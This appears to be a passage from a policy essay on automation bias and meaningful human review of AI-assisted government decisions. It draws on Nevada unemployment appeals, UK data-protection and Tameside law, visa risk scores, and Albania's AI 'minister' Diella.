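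Green first finds that most of the evidence contradicts the assumption. People tend to follow bad advice and reject good advice, even when they are free to decide for themselves. London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training somewhat reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

The other finding is that promising human review benefits institutions by making a doubtful system look safe and giving managers someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, both the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

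Most of Green's evidence comes from risk scores and older kinds of automation, but a language model gives its user much more to check, including reasons and citations. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a referee's task. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, whose work includes helping people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so the chatbot was right 53 percent of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

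The chatbot's suggestions helped overall. Caseworkers who worked alone got 49 percent of the questions right, compared with 70 percent for those with a chatbot. But on questions where the chatbot was sometimes wrong, accuracy was 38 percent without a suggestion and about 18 points lower with a wrong one. The drop was largest on easy questions, where wrong suggestions cut accuracy by around two-thirds, even though caseworkers would mostly have answered these correctly on their own.

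They also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their opinion of a chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They followed its suggestions about 70 percent of the time regardless of quality, so they rejected some good advice too. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65 percent of the hard questions right. The invented example of a referee who spoils 2 percent of correct drafts is optimistic by comparison.

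A Nevada referee should do better than the caseworkers, because referees specialise in one area of law and have heard the witnesses. Only 4 percent of the caseworkers called themselves very familiar with the questions. Some research supports this expectation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and the four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public did identification tasks in which the AI sometimes gave wrong advice. The predicted rate of following the wrong advice was 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public.

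Even 8 percent matters in an office that issues thousands of rulings. Experience with chatbots may not protect anyone from a chatbot's mistakes. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong. People who considered themselves familiar with the subject also did worse when the answer was wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Correcting a draft in Nevada also takes extra work. A referee who agrees with the draft signs it, while one who disagrees has to rewrite it and then faces an investigation into the discrepancy.

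A second trial, in Colorado's unemployment office, tested whether AI drafts save officials time. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, had eight officials write follow-up questions to workers and employers for 200 past claims. In alternate weeks, a language model suggested questions that they could edit. The agency's quality reviewers then compared the results without knowing which officials had used the model.

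The model saved an average of four seconds per claim, which was not statistically significant, and the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality. But all eight officials called it useful, and half thought it saved time. On hard claims, the time they spent editing the model's questions offset the time they saved on writing. The model was small and is now old, and it drafted questions rather than rulings, so a current system might do much better. Still, the trial is a good reason to distrust officials' own impressions of how much time they save, including Stanfield's.

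### Poland and the override rate

Override rates are an appealing but uncertain way to judge referees. The standard example is Poland, where job centres began using a computer questionnaire in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person, entered the answers, and could change the computer's category. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The government abolished the system in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against part of its legal basis.

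The clerks probably deferred to the computer, since a short questionnaire is unlikely to have placed 99 people in 100 correctly. But the rate doesn't prove they did, because it would be the same if the system were excellent or if clerks adjusted the answers they typed in to get the category they wanted.

A high override rate is no more informative. Suppose three referees each receive 1,000 drafts, 100 of which reach the wrong result, and changing a draft always reverses its result.

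| Referee | Drafts changed | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong rulings issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes exactly the wrong ones | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes one in ten at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first two referees have the same override rate, but one gets every ruling right and the other does more harm than the referee who never reads a draft. An agency's records show only how many drafts each referee changed. Filling in the next two columns requires knowing which drafts were wrong. The same problem arose with the mid-Atlantic bail judges, who often overrode the machine and mostly made things worse.

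European and British data protection authorities have warned that if people agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. Green objects that if an agency distrusts a system so much that it wants staff to overrule it regularly, the agency should improve the system or stop using it. Staff could also easily meet a target for overrides without reading anything. A very low override rate is still a good reason to look more closely, as long as the agency then finds out why it is low.

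### How to test a referee

The most direct test is to insert known errors. The agency takes a sound draft, removes Ortega's text message from the findings, reverses the result and sends it to the referee who heard her case. If the referee signs it, the agency stops the ruling before it goes out, explains the test and gives the referee the original draft. Gosciak and colleagues used planted errors to measure something that an override rate could not have shown.

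If referees catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent. That is precise enough to judge an office, but not an individual referee. Referees also have to review some drafts without planted errors, to show how often they spoil correct ones. Someone also has to check the answer key, which may be incomplete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* reports that some apparent mistakes by one AI tool were real laws that the US Department of Labor's own list had missed.

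Planted errors show only whether referees catch the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. To find other mistakes, a second referee can decide a random sample of cases from the recording and documents, without seeing the draft. The best evidence that this works is Colorado's blind comparison, which showed no gain where officials had reported one. Two careful referees will sometimes disagree about whether to believe Ortega, so the agency first needs to measure how often referees disagree when neither has seen a draft. Only disagreement above that rate suggests that the AI drafts are affecting the rulings.

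Referees can also record their own view after the hearing, before they see the draft, in two lines such as "Ortega complained, text message confirms it, allow benefits". Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved how they used an algorithm's advice. The notes can also show whether the drafts are misleading referees, which is the case if referees often switch to the draft's conclusion and the second referee usually agrees with their original view. Some referees will cling to a first impression or write the note carelessly, but this is probably the best of the measures for Nevada, because the referee has just heard the evidence.

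The case for a minimum reading time is weaker. In the food stamp experiment, the chatbot's text appeared gradually and caseworkers skipped ahead on only 13 percent of questions, but wrong suggestions still misled them. A referee could also answer email until a twenty-minute timer ran out. The timer may be more useful as a limit on managers, who can't set a target of forty rulings a day if the software won't allow it.

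The last measure is to protect referees who disagree with the drafts. Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts knows they are holding up an office built for speed. This is a critic's prediction, but it fits the finding that people correct fewer errors when correcting takes extra work. Some child protection and youth justice agencies have made disagreeing even harder by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. Nevada could instead ask referees for a one-sentence explanation whether or not they agree with the draft. It could also report discrepancies to the people who maintain the system without naming the referee, and leave overrides out of performance reviews. None of the experiments described here tested such protections, so the agency would have to check whether referees caught more planted errors once the protections were in place.

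All of this takes time. The next table uses invented assumptions for an office that issues 1,000 rulings.

| Measure | Assumption | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 50 drafts, an hour to prepare each and half an hour of extra review | 75 |
| Second referee without the draft | 50 cases, an hour and a half each | 75 |
| View recorded before the draft | 5 minutes for every case | 83 |
| Minimum reading time | Raises the review from 10 to 20 minutes | 167 |
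| Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing | 2 minutes for every case | 33 |
| **Total** | | **433** |

If a ruling really takes three hours without AI, replacing that work with a ten-minute review saves about 2,830 hours per 1,000 rulings, and the five measures together take up 15 percent of that. If the average is only one hour, the saving is about 830 hours and the measures take up more than half. An agency therefore needs an accurate figure for how long its referees take now before it decides how much time to spend on testing. If it has to cut back, it should drop the reading timer first, since that takes the most time and has the least evidence behind it.

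Tests run only before launch may also make the system look better than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who respond more to an algorithm when they see its recommendations in a larger share of their cases. If referees behave that way, a trial that supplies drafts in half of the cases will understate how much they defer to the drafts once every case has one.

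### Approval before use

Green would require an agency to publish a two-part justification before adopting an algorithm for important decisions.

The first part explains why the algorithm is suitable at all. Green would forbid some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the system was. For other uses, suitability depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the system has done in rigorous, open tests. A reliable system could make decisions that need little discretion largely by itself, while an unreliable one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In cases between these, people would normally decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

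In the second part, the agency has to show that the proposed human review works. It would run experiments, perhaps with members of the public first because that is quick, and then with the officials who would do the job. It would also explain how it will monitor those officials after launch. The public or an elected body would then review the report, and the agency couldn't use the system without approval. Green's precedents include Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission for surveillance technology, and the US procedure in which federal agencies publish draft regulations and respond to comments.

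Nevada did less than this. Its Board of Examiners, made up of the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state, approved the contract, and the agency tested the system's rulings on old appeals. The 90 percent target measures how often state workers think the system is right, but the agency's assurances about human review depend on how many of the remaining mistakes referees would catch. If the workers who judged the test rulings read them before forming their own view, automation bias could also have inflated the measured accuracy.

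Part of Green's scheme is out of date. Green is wary of algorithms in discretionary decisions because they follow predetermined rules and can't adapt to unusual circumstances. But a language model can respond to Ortega's story about an extractor fan even if no rule mentions one. Tests can show whether it responds well, so they now deserve more weight than how much discretion a decision involves.

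One objection to Green's procedure is that public consultation is slow, and delay hurts the people the procedure is supposed to protect, such as a cook who can't pay the rent. Keeping people in charge in the meantime also has risks. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44 percent of food stamp denials are wrong, and that the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90 to 52 percent during the pandemic. An agency with 40,000 people waiting might sensibly accept an imperfect system if they would otherwise wait another year.

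The objection is weaker in Nevada than it looks. About a year and a half passed between the contract and the planned launch in spring 2026, because the system wasn't accurate enough. Colorado's trial needed at least five weeks, eight officials and six reviewers. Nevada could have run a similar trial while Google's system was improving, and held a public review of the results, without delaying anyone's appeal. Even a small trial takes staff away from live cases, as Colorado's agency found, but Nevada's backlog had already shrunk to a fraction of its peak.

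In a real emergency, a legislature could let an agency start before the review is complete. The permission might lapse after six months unless the agency publishes the share of planted errors that its referees caught. Dina Neal, a state senator whose AI oversight bill failed in 2025, told The Nevada Independent that she will bring back a bill in the 2027 session. That bill could include this condition.

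## British law on officials who rely on AI

Many British officials who use AI have only a file and an AI summary of it, whereas Nevada's referees have heard the witnesses before they read a draft. Since February 2026, people in Britain have had four specific safeguards when a machine alone makes an important decision about them, but not when an official makes the decision using AI advice. A rule from a 1970s court case about grammar schools may determine how much an official who uses such advice has to find out about the AI system.

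### The four safeguards of Article 22C

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Parliament has since replaced Article 22 of this "UK GDPR" with Articles 22A to 22D, through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025). The old article allowed automated decisions with serious effects only in three situations. The new ones generally allow them if the authority or company offers four safeguards. Under Article 22C, it must:

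1. give the person information about the decision;
2. let the person make representations about it;
3. let the person obtain human intervention;
4. let the person contest it.

The safeguards apply to "significant" decisions, meaning those with a legal effect or a similarly serious one. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, gives a visa refusal as an example in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO's companion guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), says that the person must learn what affected their own case and that a general description of the system isn't enough. A human reviewer should have all the data the system used, and the authority must respond within a month, or three months if the case is complex.

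Article 22B is stricter about sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity. An automated decision may use such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if a law or contract requires the decision and there is a substantial public interest.

These rules cover only decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". According to the ICO's draft, a person is meaningfully involved if they review the case before the decision takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations, and have the authority to change the result. They must do this in every case, so spot checks don't count. Designing the system doesn't count either, so a programmer can't be treated as the human decision-maker just for having built it.

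Read literally, however, the draft could exclude a calculation like Robodebt's. The ICO thinks software may not be making a decision if it merely applies a simple rule that a person has set, as when a shop's system rejects a type of payment card. The ICO presumably doesn't intend to exclude calculations like Robodebt's, since it counts setting someone's tax bill as a significant decision, but the final guidance should make that clear. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

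Police and intelligence services work under looser versions of the rules. The police, for example, can withhold the safeguards to protect an investigation if a person properly reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision does not count as automated if the process gives a human the opportunity to accept, reject or influence it.

### What an office gains from a signature

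If a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, neither the four safeguards nor the restriction on sensitive data applies. This is partly reasonable, because the safeguards mainly give people access to a human, and someone whose case an official has considered has already had that access. But, as in Germany and Finland, the rule also gives authorities a reason to have an official sign a decision that the machine has effectively made.

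Officials may be strongly tempted to sign automated refusals after only a brief look, because this saves so much time. In a hypothetical example, a visa office refuses 10,000 applications a year on the basis of a risk score. If software issues the refusals alone, and a fifth of the applicants ask for a 45-minute human review, officials spend 1,500 hours a year on reviews. If an official instead considers each refusal for 20 minutes before it goes out, the work takes about 3,300 hours. If the official looks at each one for two minutes and signs it, the work takes about 330 hours.

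Having an official sign each automated decision after two minutes is the cheapest option. On the ICO's reading it is also unlawful, because the decision is still automated and the office hasn't provided the safeguards. An honest office therefore has a reason to automate openly and offer reviews. But an applicant who receives a letter with an official's name on it can't tell how long the official spent on the file, so a careless office has a reason to use the signature anyway.

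The ICO found something similar when it looked at recruitment. Most employers believed they used automated tools only to support their managers' decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that the tools were making decisions alone. In one case study, a manager trained to review every candidate's score looked properly at the "green" candidates but only glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated. If visa officers behaved like that manager, the applicants with the worst scores would get the least human attention, although they have the most to lose from a mistake.

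That evidence concerns employers, and officials may be more careful. However, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions inconsistent use of meaningful human involvement. A critic of the new law complained in Computer Weekly that public bodies were already avoiding some restrictions by pointing to human input.

Article 22D lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement. They could make the problem worse by declaring that a signature is enough, or reduce it by requiring a visa officer to record a view before seeing the score.

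### Grammar schools in Tameside

A signature doesn't free an authority from the ordinary law on how public bodies make decisions. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that part of this law, the duty to inquire, should govern officials' use of AI. (This is not the Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.)

The duty comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, a 1976 House of Lords decision that law reports date to 1977. Tameside's council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with non-selective comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to help. The education secretary thought the council was acting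 unreasonably and ordered it to go ahead with the comprehensive schools.

Lord Diplock, one of the judges, reviewed that order by considering whether the minister had asked himself the right question and then taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether its selection procedure was a good one. The minister lost because, although he knew about the teachers' threat, he hadn't found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

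Later courts have kept the duty within narrow limits. In 2014, in a case about the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that what to investigate, and how far, is mainly the authority's decision. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed (the *Wednesbury* standard), not just because further inquiries would have been sensible. In a 2019 immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

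The *Tameside* duty is well suited to the problem of AI advice because it requires the "vigilant information seeking" that an official with automation bias gives up. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) quotes this phrase from a 1996 source.

### Inquiries into the machine

Samiul Huq argues that an official who relies on AI must inquire into the system as well as the case. Someone in the authority needs to know whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is, and the more the official relies on it, the more they need to know. For example, an official who refuses a visa mainly because of an AI system's score needs far more information about the system than one who uses AI to put documents in date order.

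Samiul Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, thinks the duty should be more demanding whenever AI contributes significantly to a decision, and doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough. Craig suggests that courts might review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate, because information about a system's reliability may become so central that deciding without it would be irrational.

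The two would agree about an authority that never tested its system, but might disagree about one that tested it once, two years ago, and never checked how it performed for different groups. A judge applying the existing standard could regret the missing checks but still find that a reasonable authority might have been satisfied, while under a stricter standard the authority would have to justify leaving them out. The existing standard may be enough for a tourist visa. Craig has the better argument when a mistake could send someone back to torture, particularly since the authority controls nearly all the evidence about its system.

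*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) is a legal opinion by three barristers for Open Rights Group, a digital rights group. It covers two generative AI tools, one that summarises asylum interviews and one that searches the Home Office's information about the countries people have fled. The barristers think that the Home Office has a "heightened" *Tameside* duty and should measure how often the tools are wrong, whether they make officials' decisions worse, whether they disadvantage particular groups and whether another method could save as much time. They think it should also keep checking these things after launch.

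In the Home Office's pilot, 9 percent of the interview summaries were inaccurate, but the published figure doesn't show how serious the errors were. They could range from a misspelt village, which may not matter, to an omitted arrest, which could decide the claim. For the search tool, the pilot apparently measured only whether users trusted it, and 5 percent were not confident in its accuracy. Users' confidence is a poor substitute for testing the tool, as Colorado's unemployment office discovered.

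The summaries also don't link to the passages they summarise, so officials can't easily check them. The barristers see no legal problem if officials properly consider all the original material as well. That is the safest way for the Home Office to use the summaries, but it saves the least time. Links to the transcript would let officials check the important points quickly.

As far as the barristers could tell, the Home Office doesn't tell applicants about the tools or show them the summaries. The barristers think this is probably unlawful, because a person with so much at stake should be able to correct mistakes in an account of their own interview. A campaign group commissioned the opinion. The barristers also relied on public information, so the Home Office may have done tests that it hasn't published. Even so, showing applicants their summaries would be an easy and effective check, because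 an asylum seeker is more likely than an official to notice that a summary leaves out an arrest.

### A refused visa

Suppose Benali, a self-employed dressmaker from Casablanca, applies to visit her sister in Leeds for three weeks. An official must judge whether she will leave afterwards. His screen shows a "high risk" rating for overstaying, and he refuses her application.

The official fails on Lord Diplock's first question if he asked himself only whether Benali's rating was high, because that was the wrong question to ask. The rating is evidence about whether she will go home, but he has to decide that himself, using her evidence as well.

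To answer the second question, he needs to know how well the rating predicts overstaying. In this example, the Home Office tested the system on 10,000 past visitors, of whom 300, or 3 percent, overstayed. The system rated 1,000 of them high-risk, and 150 of those overstayed. A high-risk visitor was therefore five times as likely as the average visitor to overstay, but 85 percent of high-risk visitors went home on time. An official who has never seen these figures could easily take "high risk" to mean that Benali will probably overstay.

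A high rating means even less for self-employed visitors like Benali. Of the 1,000 visitors rated high-risk, 200 were self-employed, and only 10 of them (5 percent) overstayed. The system treats irregular income as a warning sign, but dressmakers' income is irregular because they get paid when they finish a dress.

| What the official needs to know | The answer in Benali's case | What the file should contain |
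|---|---|---|
| The system's purpose | The Home Office approved it for choosing which applications to examine closely, not for refusing them | The approved uses |
| Its tested error rates | 85 percent of high-risk visitors went home on time | The test report and the version of the system |
| Groups for which it works badly | Self-employed people | Whether the applicant belongs to one |
| The reasons for this rating | Irregular payments into her bank account | The main factors, and how he checked them |
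| Evidence the system lacked | A letter from a client who has ordered three wedding dresses for the following month | The documents he read, and his reasons for accepting or rejecting them |

The Home Office would also need to consider that its test figures cover only people who received visas, so they don't show what refused applicants would have done. Researchers faced the same difficulty with New York's jailed defendants.

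None of this guarantees Benali a visa. The official might lawfully refuse because she couldn't explain who was paying for the trip. The duty to inquire concerns how he reaches the decision, so if she wins in court, the Home Office will normally just have to decide again.

The file has to show what the official did at the time, because the Home Office can't normally justify an uninformed refusal by testing the system afterwards. A written statement that he "carefully considered the limitations of the score" is weak evidence, since a language model could add that sentence to every refusal. A log of the documents he opened, and a short note of his own view written before he saw the rating, would be harder to produce without doing the work. But the log can't prove that he thought about the client's letter after opening it.

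Samiul Huq is proposing what courts should require, but an important case on equality law supports a similar conclusion. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force had used live facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its data confidential, but the court held that this didn't excuse the police. By the same reasoning, a supplier's secrecy probably shouldn't excuse an authority that doesn't know how often a visa score is wrong.

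### When the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court treated a score as an automated decision when a bank draws strongly on it. This made it harder for the scoring company or the bank to avoid Article 22 by claiming that the other made the decision.

British courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it came after Britain left the EU. But British law does require anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A British court could therefore reach a similar result if officials refused nearly everyone with a high-risk rating.

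The ruling applies Article 22 to a company that produces scores on its own account, as SCHUFA does, but many government suppliers process data on a department's instructions, which leaves the department responsible. A court also has to establish how strongly officials rely on a score. As the Polish job centres showed, there can be several explanations for why officials usually agree with the scores.

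A second EU ruling, from February 2025, may be more useful to someone like Benali. Rijo explains that under this ruling an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. If it claims that doing so would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ties the amount of human involvement to a system's impact level, and a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022), a post by the law professor Talia Gillis, notes that agencies must also complete an impact assessment and test the system for bias. These requirements apply even where a person makes the final decision, so agencies cannot avoid them by adding a human sign-off.

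Gillis criticises the Canadian tests, like most such rules, for examining only the machine, when what happens to people depends on what officials do with its output. Gillis and two colleagues showed with a mathematical model that removing a characteristic such as race from an algorithm can widen disparities if the person using it is biased. In Benali's case, testing the rating alone wouldn't show whether officials refuse self-employed people more often after seeing it. To find out, the Home Office would have to compare officials' decisions with and without the rating, as Colorado's child protection trial did.

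| Rule | When it applies | Effect of adding a person |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22C, UK | Significant decisions by a machine alone | The safeguards no longer apply, if the involvement is meaningful |
| *Tameside* duty, UK | Any public decision | None: the authority must still be properly informed |
| SCHUFA, EU | Scores on which a decision-maker relies heavily | None, if the person mostly follows the score |
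| Canada's directive | Federal systems, with stricter rules for higher impact | None: the authority must still assess and test the system |

The EU is still revising its own rules. Article 22 had not changed by early December 2026. The member states agreed on a joint position in October but still have to reach agreement with the European Parliament.

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight. Under Article 14, a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for systems such as visa risk scores.

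### Who can carry the responsibility

The official who refused Benali could read her bank statements and telephone her client, but he could not commission a test of the system, change the cut-off for a high rating or read the supplier's contract. If his manager expects sixty decisions a day, he has eight minutes for each, which isn't enough to read the evidence, let alone a report on error rates.

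The official doesn't carry the legal responsibility alone. Benali would bring her case against the home secretary, and as Samiul Huq notes, the authority remains legally responsible for an AI-assisted decision. The *Tameside* duty therefore falls on an organisation that has the resources to test its systems. If the Home Office never tested the rating, the refusal could be unlawful even if the official read the file carefully.

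The ICO's criteria also give the department a reason to provide officials with enough training and authority. An official who lacks either isn't meaningfully involved, so the decision counts as automated and the department owes Benali the four safeguards. But the criterion that the official understand the system's "logic" is unrealistic, because nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches a result. The barristers advising Open Rights Group quote Anthropic, a leading AI developer, as writing that its models "arrive inscrutable to us". Officials can learn which mistakes a system tends to make, and the final guidance should require that instead.

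After a scandal, a department can still blame a junior official by producing a file with his name on it and a training slide telling him not to rely on the rating. Detroit's investigators took the blame for a wrongful arrest in much the same way. Like a bail judge, the official may also risk less blame by following the rating than by departing from it.

A fairer arrangement would make people responsible for what they can control. The official would answer for reading the evidence and giving honest reasons, and a named senior official for choosing the system, testing it and giving staff enough time. Finland's published decisions already name the people who approve its automated systems, and Britain could do the same for systems that only give advice. An official who reported that the rating seemed wrong for dressmakers would have met his responsibility, and the senior official would have to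 explain what happened next.

Suppliers are the hardest to hold responsible. The *Tameside* duty applies to public authorities, not to the companies that sell to them. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations often have less power and fewer resources. It concluded that whoever is best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it.

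This is truer of a district council than of the Home Office, which can refuse to buy a system unless the supplier provides test results and reports faults. A council that rents a standard product may not be able to insist on those terms. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI in local decision making*, warns that it can become unclear who is responsible when councils use other companies' platforms, and that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where an important input came from. Councils could buy jointly and insist on the same terms as the Home Office, but only a change in the law could make suppliers answer directly to people like Benali.

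### The campaign for new rules

Open Rights Group thinks the present law leaves too much to individuals. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), written for the group, argues that people shouldn't have to discover and challenge unlawful systems themselves. Benali, for instance, would have to find out that a rating existed, hire a lawyer and bring a case from Morocco for the sake of a three-week holiday.

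Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes that authorities assess a system's effect on human rights before using it, report incidents, and audit systems regularly. The audits could provide technical evidence for courts if necessary. Permission for high-risk systems would expire unless renewed. Approval would cover only specified uses, so an authority would need fresh approval for new ones. This rule would have helped Benali, because the Home Office in the example had approved the rating only for choosing which files to examine.

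Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) adds that a court ruling against one system can't fix systemic problems. That is true of many rulings, but it understates the effect of the *Tameside* duty. If a court held that the Home Office had never properly tested the rating, every refusal that relied on it could be challenged on the same ground. The Home Office could still avoid such a ruling by settling with the person who sues, as Australia's government did for a time in Robodebt.

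The government has not brought in a general law on AI. It relies on existing law, on regulators such as the ICO and on its *AI Playbook*, which tells departments to keep "meaningful human control at the right stage". The barristers doubt that courts would enforce the Playbook as a whole, although it could help show what a reasonable authority would do.

Ministers' main argument for using AI is that it benefits public services. According to Open Rights Group, the government has claimed savings of between £45 billion and £87 billion a year. The group calls such claims unproven and warns that errors, legal challenges and human oversight could leave taxpayers worse off. Public bodies' AI contracts are reportedly worth £3.35 billion in total, so a tenth of the lower savings estimate would more than cover them in one year. The contract figure leaves out the staff time that proper checking takes,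 but savings on this scale would also pay for a great deal of testing.

On 14 September, the Joint Committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator. A new prime minister had taken office over the summer and given Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a wider role and the right to attend Cabinet. The government had two months to reply. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed "with no commitments".

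## Albania's AI minister and the limits of public office

Benali can take the home secretary to court over her refused visa because a minister answers for the department's decisions. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, which covers everything the state buys, from road repairs to hospital equipment. His announcement suggested that software could replace the person who answers for decisions, but the legal documents described a more limited role for Diella.

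### What the decrees said

Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella, which began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find documents on the government's website. That September, the president issued two decrees, one appointing Rama as prime minister and the other appointing his cabinet. JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) reports that the decrees' passages on Diella made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence. The decrees therefore gave Diella no powers.

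Rama followed this reading when parliament met on 18 September. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, he gave Diella the floor during his own speech and explained that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities. An avatar in traditional dress appeared on the screens. In a speech quoted in Periskopi's *Diella talks in the vault*, it argued that the constitution is about duty and transparency rather than flesh and blood. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

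Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over the age of 18, conditions that software can't easily meet. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, by the law firm Akin Gump, notes these requirements and describes the appointment as symbolic.

### What Diella has done in tenders

According to Akin Gump, Rama promised that Diella would help rid public tenders of corruption completely. The idea is appealing because an official who evaluates bids may have a relative at one of the firms or take bribes. Software has no such personal interests, and it can apply the same criteria to every bid and keep a record for auditors.

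Rama presented a new procurement model in November 2026, in a speech that appears in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He said Diella would assemble a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. It would also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids.

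Most of this was still a plan. Rama said the government was ready to start building the new system and that Diella was "being prepared" for its tasks. The economy minister aimed to start using AI in procurement in the autumn of the following year, apparently 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. The public broadcaster RTSH reported that a second assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join Diella (Kokonozi 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). More than a year after the appointment, there was no sign that Diella had evaluated or awarded a tender. The government also said that humans would still make the decisions, so the "minister" is now supposed to help officials make them.

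In the same speech, Rama defended Albania's record. In 2012, 31 percent of procurement procedures had no open competition, compared with 2.4 percent in the year before the speech. In 2025, 23 percent of contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3 percent in the EU. If the figures are accurate, these are large improvements, but Albania made them before Diella had any role in tenders, so they don't support the case for AI. The single-bid figure can also mislead, because colluding firms can submit bids designed to lose.

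A hypothetical tender shows how much an incorruptible evaluator could achieve. Two firms bid to resurface a road. The cheaper bid gets 100 points for price, and the other gets proportionally fewer. Engineers award each bid up to 100 points for quality.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €1.0 million (100 points) | €1.2 million (83 points) |
| Quality | 70 points | 95 points |
| Total if price counts for 70 percent | **91** | 87 |
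| Total if price counts for 50 percent | 85 | **89** |

An official who has taken a bribe from Firm B can set the weight for price at 50 percent before the bids arrive, and even an honest evaluator will then choose Firm B. Software that only scores bids removes one opportunity for bribery but leaves this earlier one open. Rama's plan is better in this respect because it also covers the specifications. But firms would then have reason to bribe the people who set up the system, choose its default weights and decide which registers it relies on.

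### The investigation of AKSHI

Some of those people are likely to work at AKSHI. Prosecutors allege that its leaders rigged tenders, steered contracts to a criminal group and took kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money.

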